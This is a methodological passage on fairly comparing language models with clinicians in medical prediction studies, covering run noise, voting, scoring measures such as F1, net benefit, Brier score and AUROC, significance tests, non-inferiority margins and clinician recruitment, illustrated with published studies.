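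| Runs | Error from runs | Error from patients | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.35 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.35 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.35 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few runs. Miller's rule is to add runs until *σ*²/*K* is much smaller than the variance between patients. Here five runs bring *σ*²/*K* down to 0.01, less than a tenth of the variance between patients (0.11), so further runs would hardly help. Runs can also be expensive. One run of Bao and colleagues' 546 cases with the agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $80, so a hundred would cost about $8,000.

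To estimate *σ*² for a real model, an evaluator can run it twice and halve the share of patients whose answers changed between right and wrong. Doctorina's answers changed in this way for 22 of 150 patients, so *σ*² is about 22/150/2 = 0.073, and the standard error from run noise is about 2.2 points for one run. Two runs would typically differ by about 3 points, so the observed difference of 1.3 points could easily come from run noise. The formula works for any score that is an average over patients. It doesn't work for the AUROC, which compares patients with one another, so the evaluator should calculate the AUROC separately for each run and report how much it varies.

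The usual confidence interval for a single run already includes ordinary run noise. In the invented test, the standard error from a single run, √(0.8 × 0.2/200), is also 2.83 points. But the interval doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as a lower effort setting or a server fault. Running the model on several days can reveal such problems, as long as each repetition starts a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer.

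Repetition matters most when the competitors' scores are close. Doctorina's lead over Claude Opus 5 was 8.0 points in the main run, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.3. In the second run it was 6.7 points, and the interval included zero (−0.7 to 14.0). A study with only the first run would have reported a statistically significant win. Doctorina's lead over the physicians was large enough that both runs supported the same conclusion.

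In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two language models answer the same questions, the noise between repeated runs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs therefore lets an evaluator detect much smaller differences between the models. The evaluator can't do the same with doctors because, as Wang notes, people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

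The published result should include every run. Nkansah and colleagues had four runs of Doctorina. They excluded two because the development lead had traced them to a different version of the software. From the other two, they chose the one with fewer technical failures as their main result. They acknowledge that this choice may have favoured Doctorina, because failures counted as wrong answers. Averaging the two runs would have given an accuracy of 81.3% and a lead of 24.3 points over the physicians, so the choice hardly affected the comparison, but it could have changed the outcome if the gap had been small.

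### Combining answers by vote

Averaging accuracy over five runs gives a more precise estimate of how often a single run is right, but it does not make the model more accurate. A majority vote, which uses the answer that most runs gave for each patient, can change the model's accuracy because it changes the answers.

Suppose the model is right about a patient in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of exactly three right answers out of five is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%. The chance of four is 36% and of five 17%, so the vote is right 84% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for other patients:

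| Right in single runs | Right by a five-run vote |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be its final answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the invented test, the model was right half the time on the 40 uncertain patients, so voting wouldn't change its expected accuracy. If it were right about them in 70% of runs, voting would raise its accuracy on all 200 patients from 84% to 87%. If it were right about them in only 40% of runs, voting would lower its overall accuracy from 78% to 76%.

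The evaluator must set the voting rule before seeing the outcomes. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, the rule was how many of the three answers had to be yes for the combined forecast to count as survival. They chose the number that gave the highest sensitivity plus specificity in the same 100 patients they used to report the results. It was two for GPT-4 and one for GPT-4 Omni, although one passage in their paper swaps these numbers. Choosing the rule this way makes the reported performance look too good, as does picking the best of ten prompts on the test patients. A simple majority avoids the problem because nobody has to fit it to the data.

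Diagnoses need a more precise rule, because there are more than two possible answers. For one comparison, Bao and colleagues counted a case as correct when at least three of the five runs were right. If a patient has appendicitis, and two runs give that diagnosis while the other three give three different ones, the case counts as wrong even though appendicitis is the most common answer.

If the evaluator takes a vote over the model's runs, the fairest comparison is with a group of doctors whose answers are combined by the same rule. If five doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time. Real doctors share some mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller, but combining their answers can still help. When Bao and colleagues averaged three clinicians' estimates of the risk of death within 90 days, the average ranked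 patients better than two of the three clinicians did alone.

A hospital may still want to compare a model's vote over five runs with one doctor's prediction, because it could easily run the model five times but has only one doctor on the night shift. That is a reasonable comparison of two ways of working, as long as the study states that it combined the model's answers but not the doctors', and reports the model's average accuracy in single runs. Without that average, readers can't tell how much of the model's lead came from voting.

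### A hundred runs are not a hundred doctors

With a hundred runs on the 200 invented patients, the evaluator has 20,000 answers, 80% of them right. Treating these as 20,000 independent patients, which Miller warns against, gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% plus or minus 0.6 points. The correct margin is 4.6 points, because the test still has only 200 patients. If those patients are unusually easy, every run scores higher as a result.

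Running the model more times also can't show how other doctors would have done. Scores from a hundred doctors would show how much doctors vary, because they differ in training, experience and caution, but a hundred runs show only how much one model varies with one prompt. In the invented test, the model gets the same 20 patients wrong in every run, while another doctor might get some of them right.

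Doctorina's second run used the same 150 cases, and Nkansah and colleagues compared it with the answers the eight physicians had already given. The result makes it unlikely that Doctorina's lead came from a lucky run, but it can't show whether eight other physicians would have done better.

Doctorina's lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. With only 30 cases per physician, much of that spread could be chance, but some may reflect real differences in skill. The researchers recruited the physicians through direct professional contacts and didn't record how many they had approached. The confidence interval for the main lead, 17.7 to 32.7 points, treats these eight physicians as fixed, so the uncertainty about physicians in general is larger. Testing more physicians would reduce that uncertainty, but running Doctorina again would not.

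## Scoring the predictions and testing the difference

The evaluator's choice of score can decide who wins. In the invented hospital study, the language model correctly predicted the outcomes of 80 of the 100 patients. The five doctors averaged 72, barely more than the 70 they would have got right by predicting survival for everyone.

### How the measure can decide the winner

Suppose the model was right about 80 patients, identifying 10 of the 30 deaths with no false alarms. The median doctor, who was right about 72 patients, identified 20 deaths but raised 18 false alarms. The table shows scores for both, along with two rules that use no information about the patient.

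| | Model | Median doctor | Alarm for nobody | Alarm for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths identified (of 30) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| False alarms (of 70) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Net benefit, acting at 20% risk | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Net benefit, acting at 50% risk | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.40 |

The F1 score is

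2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of deaths correctly predicted, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed deaths. For the doctor, that is 40/(40 + 18 + 10), or 0.59. The formula leaves out the survivors whom a forecaster correctly cleared, so the result depends on which outcome the evaluator treats as the event. If the evaluator scores the prediction of survival instead, the same answers give the model 0.88 and the doctor 0.79, and the winner changes. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using F1 for models that support medical decisions.

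Net benefit takes account of how much harm each kind of error does. Its formula is

*TP*/*N* − (*FP*/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would act, for example by moving the patient to closer monitoring. Acting at 20% means accepting four unnecessary moves for each necessary one, so a false alarm costs a quarter of what an identified death is worth. The doctor's net benefit is then 0.20 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.155. The model's is 0.10, which is lower than the 0.125 a ward would get by monitoring everyone closely.

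With these numbers, the model has the higher net benefit only if the ward would act at a risk above 36%. Accuracy counts a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad, so on any one set of patients it ranks forecasters in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 50%. An evaluator who reports only accuracy has therefore chosen that threshold, perhaps without noticing. It's better to ask clinicians beforehand at what risks they would act, and to report net benefit across that range. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians in several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

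### Scores for stated risks

If both the model and the clinicians give percentages, the AUROC is a good measure of how well each ranks patients by risk, as when a ward must decide whom to see first. Calibration matters when someone will use the percentage itself, either to inform a family or to compare it with a treatment threshold. A calibration plot groups patients by predicted risk and shows what proportion of each group had the outcome, so a reader can see whether the predictions are too high, too low or wrong only at the extremes.

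The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated risk and what happened:

(1/*N*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the risk stated for patient *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. Lower is better. A stated risk of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the patient dies and 0.64 if the patient survives. The Brier score is useful for comparing two forecasters on the same patients, but it also depends on how common the outcome is, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

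The Brier score is also unfair when only one side gives percentages. If the evaluator counts the median doctor's yes as 100% and no as 0%, the doctor scores 0.28. Someone who gave every patient a 30% risk would score 0.21, which looks better. But 20 of the 38 patients this doctor predicted would die did die (53%), compared with 10 of the other 62 (16%). If the doctor had stated those two percentages, the same judgements would have scored 0.18.

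Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if, on average, no predictions can score better than the true risks. The Brier score is proper, but accuracy and F1 generally aren't. For example, ADNEX's risk estimates were too low, so the researchers adjusted them to match the observed frequencies. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, because the corrected risks put more benign tumours above 10%. An evaluator who relied on accuracy would therefore have preferred the uncorrected version. Net benefit hardly changed.

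*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) recommends that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

### Whether a language model's percentages are risks

Kuo and colleagues studied this question in their 435 patients with bleeding in the brain. GPT-5.3 Instant came fairly close to the trained clinical model in ranking the patients, with an AUROC of 0.861 to 0.874, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.913 for the clinical model. The two models' risk estimates differed much more.

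The researchers looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For well-calibrated risks, this cut-off should be near the share of patients who have the outcome, which was 20% here. The best cut-off was 16% for the trained model and between 74% and 88% for the language model. With the plainest prompt, the language model gave some patients a risk of 86% or more, but only about 44% of them died, judging from the published sensitivity and specificity.

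At a threshold of 50%, the trained model's net benefit is +0.08 and the language model's, with that prompt, is −0.16. If the harm of a false alarm equalled the benefit of identifying a death, a ward would have done better to ignore the language model than to act whenever it gave a risk of 50% or more.

The stated risks are still useful because they ranked patients well. An evaluator could use development patients to learn that a stated 86% corresponds to an actual risk of something like 40%, and convert the risks before the test. The conversion would apply only to the prompt used to derive it, since the best cut-off differed by 14 points between prompts. Two of the four prompts included solved examples, all of patients who had died, which may have pushed the risks up. But the plainest prompt had no examples, and its best cut-off was also 86%.

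Kuo and colleagues tested one model on one table of findings, and the model's percentages were useful for ranking patients but not as estimates of their risk of death.

### Close in years, worse in order

Forecasts of how long patients will live can also score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose three patients live for one, two and three years. A forecaster who predicts two years for all of them is wrong by eight months on average but doesn't identify who will die first. Another who predicts two, three and four years is wrong by a year each time but gets the order right.

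Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found this kind of split with Survprompt, which turns a cancer patient's record into a short vignette and prompts a language model for the patient's chance of being alive at 21 points, six months apart, from now to ten years ahead. The researchers calculated an expected survival time from the answers. They tried nine models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol based on results for patients outside the test set. No clinicians took part in the study, which compared the language model with random survival forests. These are trained clinical models made of many decision trees, and there was a separate one for each cancer and cohort.

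The patients had one of five cancers and came from two cohorts, the public MSK-CHORD and a private one from the Providence hospitals in the US. In the table, a lower error and a higher c-index are better. The c-index measures how well the predictions rank patients.

| | Error in years, Survprompt | Error in years, trained model | c-index, Survprompt | c-index, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
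| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

For lung cancer, Survprompt's error was within 10% of the trained model's, and for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD it was smaller than the trained model's. The gap was wider for colorectal cancer in Providence (7.71 years against 6.54). Survprompt ranked patients less accurately than the trained model did for every cancer in both cohorts.

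Survprompt also failed a calibration test in all ten combinations of cancer and cohort, while the trained models passed in six. In one passage, the researchers describe Survprompt as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for both, which means it failed. With thousands of patients, such a test can reject predicted risks that are only slightly off, but here the error was also visible in the survival curves. Survprompt's average curve stayed close to the real one for the first three to five years, then tended to underestimate how many patients were still alive.

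The near-parity in years is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 35% of the prostate patients in MSK-CHORD had died, so the researchers estimated the other dates of death from the survival of similar patients, and the apparent win for prostate cancer depends largely on those estimates. The prompt also capped Survprompt's predictions at ten years. Its forecasts could give patients a rough idea of how long they might live, but the trained model would be better for a hospital that needed to identify the patients in most danger.

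### A whole curve against a single point

A clinician's yes-or-no answers give one point on an ROC plot, while a model's percentages give a curve. Many studies plot the doctors' average sensitivity and specificity as a point, find that it falls below the model's curve, and conclude that the model is better. But the average can fall below the curve even when the model is no better than any of the doctors.

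Suppose three doctors are equally good at telling patients apart but differ in caution. They identify 50%, 80% and 95% of the deaths, with false alarms for 5%, 20% and 50% of the survivors. A model's ROC curve passes through all three points and bows upwards between them. On average, the doctors identify 75% of the deaths, with false alarms for 25% of the survivors. At that false-alarm rate, the model identifies at least 82% of the deaths. It therefore seems at least seven points better than the "average doctor", although it matches each real one exactly. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that averaging always has this effect when the doctors' points lie on such a curve.

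The effect changed the results of well-known studies. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalyzed a 2017 comparison of an image-reading system with 22 dermatologists. The dermatologists' average point lay below the system's curve, which had an area of 0.94. But a summary curve fitted through the individual dermatologists, using a method for pooling diagnostic studies, had an area of 0.97. Only four of the 22 were worse than the average point. Much newer systems have replaced that one, but the same problem arises whenever evaluators average yes-or-no answers, including in tests of today's language models.

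Calculating an AUROC from each doctor's yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem either. With a single operating point, the area is just the average of sensitivity and specificity. For GPT-5.3 Instant with the plainest prompt, that average is (0.965 + 0.56)/2, or 0.76, at the 50% cut-off, compared with an AUROC of 0.87 from its full range of percentages. Reducing the same forecasts to yes or no therefore lowers the model's AUROC by 0.11. Allowing doctors only a yes or no lowers their AUROC in a similar way, while the model is still scored on its full range of percentages.

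Picking the model's cut-off after seeing the outcomes also favours it. In the same test, moving the cut-off from 50% to 86% raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 76%.

The simplest fair comparison uses a cut-off that the evaluator fixed in advance, either on medical grounds or using data from development patients. For example, the evaluator can choose the cut-off that gives the model the same false-alarm rate as the doctors in the development patients, then compare how many deaths each identifies in the test patients. The false-alarm rates will rarely match exactly in the test patients, so the study should report both sensitivity and specificity.

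If doctors give percentages, an ROC curve can be drawn for them as well as for the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that this is artificial for tasks where doctors normally answer yes or no, such as whether a scan shows a nodule. The objection is weaker for forecasts of death or readmission, which are inherently uncertain. If only yes-or-no answers are available, a summary curve is better than an average point, but it is unreliable with few doctors. In a 2017 comparison with four radiologists, the area under their summary curve was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The AI system's area was 0.77, well inside that interval, although its developers had reported that it significantly outperformed the radiologists on F1.

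### Testing the difference patient by patient

The invented model was right about eight more patients than the median doctor. To find out whether the difference could be due to chance, the evaluator needs to know how often the two were right about the same patients.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 62 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 |

The model and the doctor were both right or both wrong about 72 patients, so those patients don't help show which is more accurate. Of the other 28, the model got 18 right and the doctor 10. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 28 patients would be like a coin toss. The chance of 28 tosses splitting at least this unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.19. This is the p-value of the exact McNemar test, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

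The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

where *d* is the difference in accuracy, *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one side got right (18 and 10), and *n* is the number of patients. The result is 8 points plus or minus 10, or about −2 to +18. The model could be slightly worse than this doctor or much better.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and here gives 0.14. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 simulated settings. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small samples. An evaluator should name the version in advance, because the choice can determine whether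 a result near 0.05 counts as significant.

The two totals aren't enough to run this test. If the model had been right and the doctor wrong about 10 patients, and the reverse had been true for 2, the scores could still be 80 and 72, but the exact p-value would be 0.04 and the interval about +1 to +15. Readers therefore can't check a study's main claim if it publishes only total scores.

The same numbers show how many patients a new study would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, when the two sides disagree on a share *s* of patients, the number is roughly

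(1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*².

With *s* = 0.28 and *d* = 0.08, this comes to about 340 patients. A study of 100 patients would detect the difference only about a third of the time. If the two sides disagreed on 12% of patients, with the same *d*, about 145 would be enough. These calculations are for a comparison with one doctor, and another doctor would have been right about different patients.

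Splitting the table by outcome can show differences that the total does not. The doctor identified 10 deaths that the model missed, and the model identified none that the doctor missed (exact p = 0.002). Among the survivors, the model avoided 18 false alarms that the doctor raised, and the doctor avoided none that the model raised. The overall p-value is 0.19 because these two large differences are in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

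### Comparing two AUROCs

McNemar's test only works on answers that are right or wrong, so comparing AUROCs requires another method, such as the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with other patients. The computer draws a new sample from the original patients, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It keeps each patient's two forecasts together, calculates the two AUROCs and records the difference. By default, the widely used software package *pROC* does this 2,000 times and keeps the numbers of patients with and without the outcome the same in every sample. The spread of the recorded differences shows how much the observed difference could vary by chance.

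DeLong's test reaches a similar result by formula. For each patient who died, it calculates the share of survivors to whom the forecaster gave a lower risk, and for each survivor, the share of patients who died to whom the forecaster gave a higher risk. It estimates the uncertainty of each AUROC from how much these shares vary between patients. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test also estimates how much the two AUROCs vary together, then divides their difference by its standard error.

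That joint variation can decide the result, so overlapping intervals are not evidence that two models perform equally well. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the trained model's interval (0.882 to 0.944) overlaps with that of the language model with the plainest prompt (0.837 to 0.911). If the two had scored separate groups of patients, the difference of 0.039 would have had a p-value of about 0.11. Because they scored the same patients and tended to do poorly on the same ones, DeLong's test gave a p-value below 0.001.

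*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that DeLong's test assumes the models are fixed and were developed without data from the test patients. If the evaluator used those patients' data to choose the prompt, the p-value will be too small. The test also accounts only for random variation in which patients were sampled.

### Why the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients

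Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the emergency records of 100 consecutive stroke patients in Haifa. They asked it for each patient's risk of dying within 90 days and averaged five runs. The AUROC was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.98. That interval runs from respectable to nearly perfect, and it is wide because only 13 patients died.

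An AUROC is the average, over the patients who died, of the share of survivors with a lower stated risk. Here, that is an average of 13 numbers. If one patient who had outranked 95% of the survivors had instead outranked 30%, the AUROC would have dropped by 0.65/13, or 0.05. A standard approximation puts the margin of error at about 0.12 with 13 deaths, whether there are 87 survivors or 870. With 130 deaths and 870 survivors, it falls to about 0.04. The approximation is rough, and the study's own interval is somewhat narrower. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group.

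The abstract emphasises that 10 of the 13 patients who died (77%) were among the 25 GPT-4 rated as highest risk. With so few deaths, the true share could be from about 50% to 92%. The researchers also used the same 100 patients to set the cut-off for the high-risk group, a GPT-4 risk estimate of 41%.

GPT-4 had a higher AUROC than two trained clinical models, PRACTICE (0.70) and PREMISE (0.77). But PRACTICE was built for patients whose clot was removed through a catheter, and only 42 of the patients in this study had that treatment. The p-values for the comparison, 0.02 and 0.07, came from a log-rank test, which is designed to compare survival between groups, not two AUROCs. The stroke specialist in the study judged treatments but didn't predict deaths, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with a doctor at that task.

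GPT-4 was also poorly calibrated. Its average stated risk was 55% for patients who died and 32% for those who survived, so its stated risks added up to about 35 deaths, but 13 patients died. In the newer test on bleeding in the brain, a later OpenAI model also overstated the risks, and it ranked patients less accurately than the trained model did.

### Many models and many subgroups

With a significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference. An evaluator who compares six language models with doctors in each of five patient age groups runs 30 tests. If the tests were independent and no model differed from the doctors, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Models tested on the same patients tend to succeed and fail together, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

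The Bonferroni correction divides the significance limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The four comparisons by Kuo and colleagues, all with p-values below 0.001, would be significant under either method.

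Some researchers argue that separate questions set in advance need no correction for multiple comparisons. The heart-scan study *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index* gave this reason for making five DeLong comparisons without one. Its combined score beat the best single blood marker by 0.915 to 0.902, with a p-value of 0.02, which is above the corrected limit of 0.01. The researchers described the advantage as small. The argument is reasonable for one main comparison named in the protocol, such as one frozen model against the doctors on all patients. It doesn't cover an advantage in patients over 80 that someone noticed afterwards, which is a reason to run a new test on other patients over 80.

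### When no difference was found

The p-value of 0.19 in the invented study doesn't show that the model and the doctor are equally good. The interval runs from −2 to +18 points, so the model could be 15 points better. Small studies often find no significant difference because they are too small to detect one. The finding that Decision2Care predicted death as well as three clinicians has the same weakness.

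To claim equivalence, an evaluator has to state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin in both directions. To claim non-inferiority, the evaluator only has to show that the model is not worse by more than the margin, so only the lower end of the interval counts. The invented model's interval runs from −2 to +18 points. With a margin of 5 points, the model is non-inferior to the doctor in accuracy because −2 is above −5, but it can't be called equivalent because +18 is above +5.

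The margin should depend on the consequences for patients. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 such patients a year and 300 of them die. If the model's sensitivity is 5 percentage points lower than the doctors', it will miss 15 more deaths a year. Clinicians, and ideally patients, can say whether that would be acceptable in return for a faster or cheaper forecast. They have to decide before anyone sees the results, because an evaluator who knows that the confidence interval extends to −2 points can find reasons to choose a margin of 3.

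A margin for accuracy alone would be dangerous here, because the model that passed the 5-point test identified 10 deaths and the doctor 20, a difference in sensitivity of 33 points. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) used a safer design, though for an image-reading system. The researchers compared the system with the average of four human readers on 118 X-rays and tested sensitivity and specificity separately, with a margin of 5 points set in advance. For signs of infection at the root of a tooth, the system's sensitivity was 68 points higher and its specificity was non-inferior. Without the specificity result, the higher sensitivity could have come from simply flagging infection more often.

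Narrower margins require larger studies. If the model and the doctor are equally accurate and disagree on 28% of patients, a study needs about 220 patients to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points, and about 880 with a margin of 5. For sensitivity, only patients who die count towards this total. If 30% of patients die, a 5-point margin would require more than 2,900 patients, with both the model and the doctor judging each one.

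## Choosing the clinicians and how many to recruit

Comparing a model with one doctor on 2,900 patients would measure that doctor's performance very precisely but show little about any other doctor's. A claim about doctors in general also depends on which doctors take part and how many.

### Who would otherwise make the prediction

In a study published in 2024, GPT-4 and two groups of doctors assessed 71 patients receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose at two Chinese hospitals. If this treatment fails, the patient needs a breathing tube, and inserting it too late can increase the risk of death. GPT-4 and the doctors used data from the first six hours to rate, on a scale of 1 to 6, how likely each patient was to need a tube within 48 hours. Fourteen patients needed one in that time.

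| | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
| Specialists in respiratory and critical care | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Non-specialist physicians | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.81 |

GPT-4's lead over the non-specialists was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but its lead over the specialists wasn't (p = 0.48). With the same answers from GPT-4, a team that had recruited only non-specialists would have reported that GPT-4 outperformed doctors, while a team that had recruited only specialists would have reported no significant difference. The specialists' interval is wide, so it's also uncertain whether GPT-4 and the specialists really performed equally well. When each group used its best cut-off, the specialists were right for about 80% of the patients, GPT-4 for about 76% and the non-specialists for about 65%.

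Each group had only three doctors, who divided the patients among themselves, so each doctor rated 23 or 24 patients. On average, fewer than five of those patients needed a tube. Later models are stronger than GPT-4, so it matters even more which doctors a study recruited.

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* compared five chatbots with 23 physicians and also found a large gap between groups of doctors. Physicians in the paediatric emergency department averaged 60.9 points and its residents 64.0, while residents in general emergency medicine averaged 44.3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.8, about 18 points above the emergency medicine residents and about one point below the paediatric ones. Newer models have replaced all five chatbots, but that doesn't change the gap between the doctors. Seniority was a poor guide to performance here, since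 the paediatric residents scored slightly higher than their senior colleagues.

A meta-analysis of 83 studies, summarised in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, found that expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate than the AI models and non-experts only 0.6% more accurate. The models included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their scores are out of date. Some of the difference between experts and non-experts may also be due to differences in the cases each study used.

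A hospital should compare the model with whoever would otherwise make the prediction. If residents decide at night who goes to intensive care, the evaluator should recruit residents, even though specialists would probably do better. If discharge nurses judge which patients are likely to return, doctors may be the wrong group. Medical students are suitable for testing whether a model predicts as well as people at their stage of training, but no ward relies on their predictions.

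Clinicians can have long experience treating a disease but little experience predicting its outcome. A stroke specialist, for example, chooses treatments every day but may never estimate a patient's chance of dying within 90 days. An evaluator can ask each recruit how often they make the tested prediction at work and whether they usually learn the outcome, since doctors who never learn it have little chance to correct their mistakes.

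Researchers who want to make claims about more than one group of clinicians have to recruit enough people in each. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, included 17 radiologists: four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. The researchers recruited more residents because they expected residents to differ more from one another.

### Recruiting, paying and keeping the doctors

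The recruitment method affects who takes part. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* recruited 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists through m3.com, an online platform for doctors. Such a platform can reach doctors from many hospitals, but those who volunteer may have more spare time or more interest in AI than most. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants, to recruit eight physicians from two Boston hospitals. Colleagues who recommend one another may have trained together and share habits, so they may represent doctors in general less well than eight strangers would.

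A hospital can avoid much of this by recruiting from the duty roster. It can invite everyone who worked on the ward in March, or a random selection of them, and record how many refused.

Pay can affect how hard the doctors try. At $5 per patient, a doctor who spends four minutes on each earns $75 an hour, and one who spends one minute earns $300. Hourly pay removes this reason to rush. A bonus for accuracy can encourage effort, but a bonus for each correct yes-or-no prediction also rewards a doctor who always predicts the more common outcome.

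A bonus based on the Brier score avoids this problem when the doctors give percentages. A doctor who believes the risk is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. The bonus has to go to everyone according to their score, because a single prize for the best doctor would reward gambling on extreme percentages.

One careless participant can noticeably lower the doctors' average. In the invented hospital study, if a sixth participant joined the five doctors and got 50 of the 100 patients right by guessing, the mean would fall from 72 to about 68. To detect carelessness, evaluators can include a few patients whose outcome is obvious and record how long each answer takes. They need to write the exclusion rule in advance and apply it before scoring anyone, because otherwise they could raise or lower the average by choosing whom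 to exclude.

Doctors may also stop early. In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, 50 physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes and completed 5.2 on average. Suppose a doctor would get 80% right on 50 easy patients and 60% on 50 hard ones. If the easy patients come first and the doctor stops halfway, the recorded accuracy is 80% instead of 70%. Giving every doctor a different random order prevents this, as long as the evaluator also scores the model on the patients that each doctor judged. Random ordering doesn't help if the doctors who find the task hardest leave altogether, so the study should report how many doctors started and how many finished.

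Smaller workloads make it easier to keep clinicians in a study. Four hundred vignettes at three minutes each would take 20 hours, which few doctors would accept. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) tested an AI system that analyses sound. Each of 32 clinicians assessed 25 patients chosen at random from the 195 in the test set, which produced 800 assessments of 192 patients, or about four per patient. Random assignment meant that no clinician was systematically given harder cases.

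### Thirty-five physicians and 404 patients

*From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* compared how well 35 physicians, eight language models and CLMBR-T, a trained clinical model, predicted which patients would make an emergency visit or have an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days. The physicians and the language models read 404 vignettes written by GPT-5, while CLMBR-T used the original data.

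| | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-T | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| Best language models (DeepSeek V3, Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5) | 0.74 | not in the abstract |
| Physicians, pooled | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.70 |

Some of CLMBR-T's lead could come from details that GPT-5 left out of the vignettes. That can't explain why the physicians scored lower than the language models, which were given the same text. The physicians' score is also about what earlier research would suggest. In an older study that compared clinicians with LACE, a bedside score for predicting readmission, the clinicians had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69.

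The language models' predictions correlated more strongly with the physicians' (0.51 to 0.65) than CLMBR-T's did (0.37). The physicians' confidence barely correlated with how well they predicted (0.07).

Individual physicians' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, and three of the 35 beat CLMBR-T. How much of that spread is due to chance depends on how many patients each physician rated, which the abstract doesn't report. The table shows how far apart the scores of 35 equally good physicians would typically be if each had a true AUROC of 0.65, half of the patients had the outcome, and the physicians' errors were independent.

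| Patients per physician | Typical lowest and highest AUROC from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 to 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 404 | 0.59 to 0.71 |

If the physicians had split the 404 patients without overlap, each would have rated 11 or 12. Chance alone would then have spread their scores much more widely than the observed 0.55 to 0.83, so each physician almost certainly rated more patients, with several physicians reading each vignette. If each rated about 70 patients, chance alone would typically produce a spread as wide as the observed one. If each rated 100, chance would account for about two thirds of the variance between physicians, and if each rated all 404, about a sixth.

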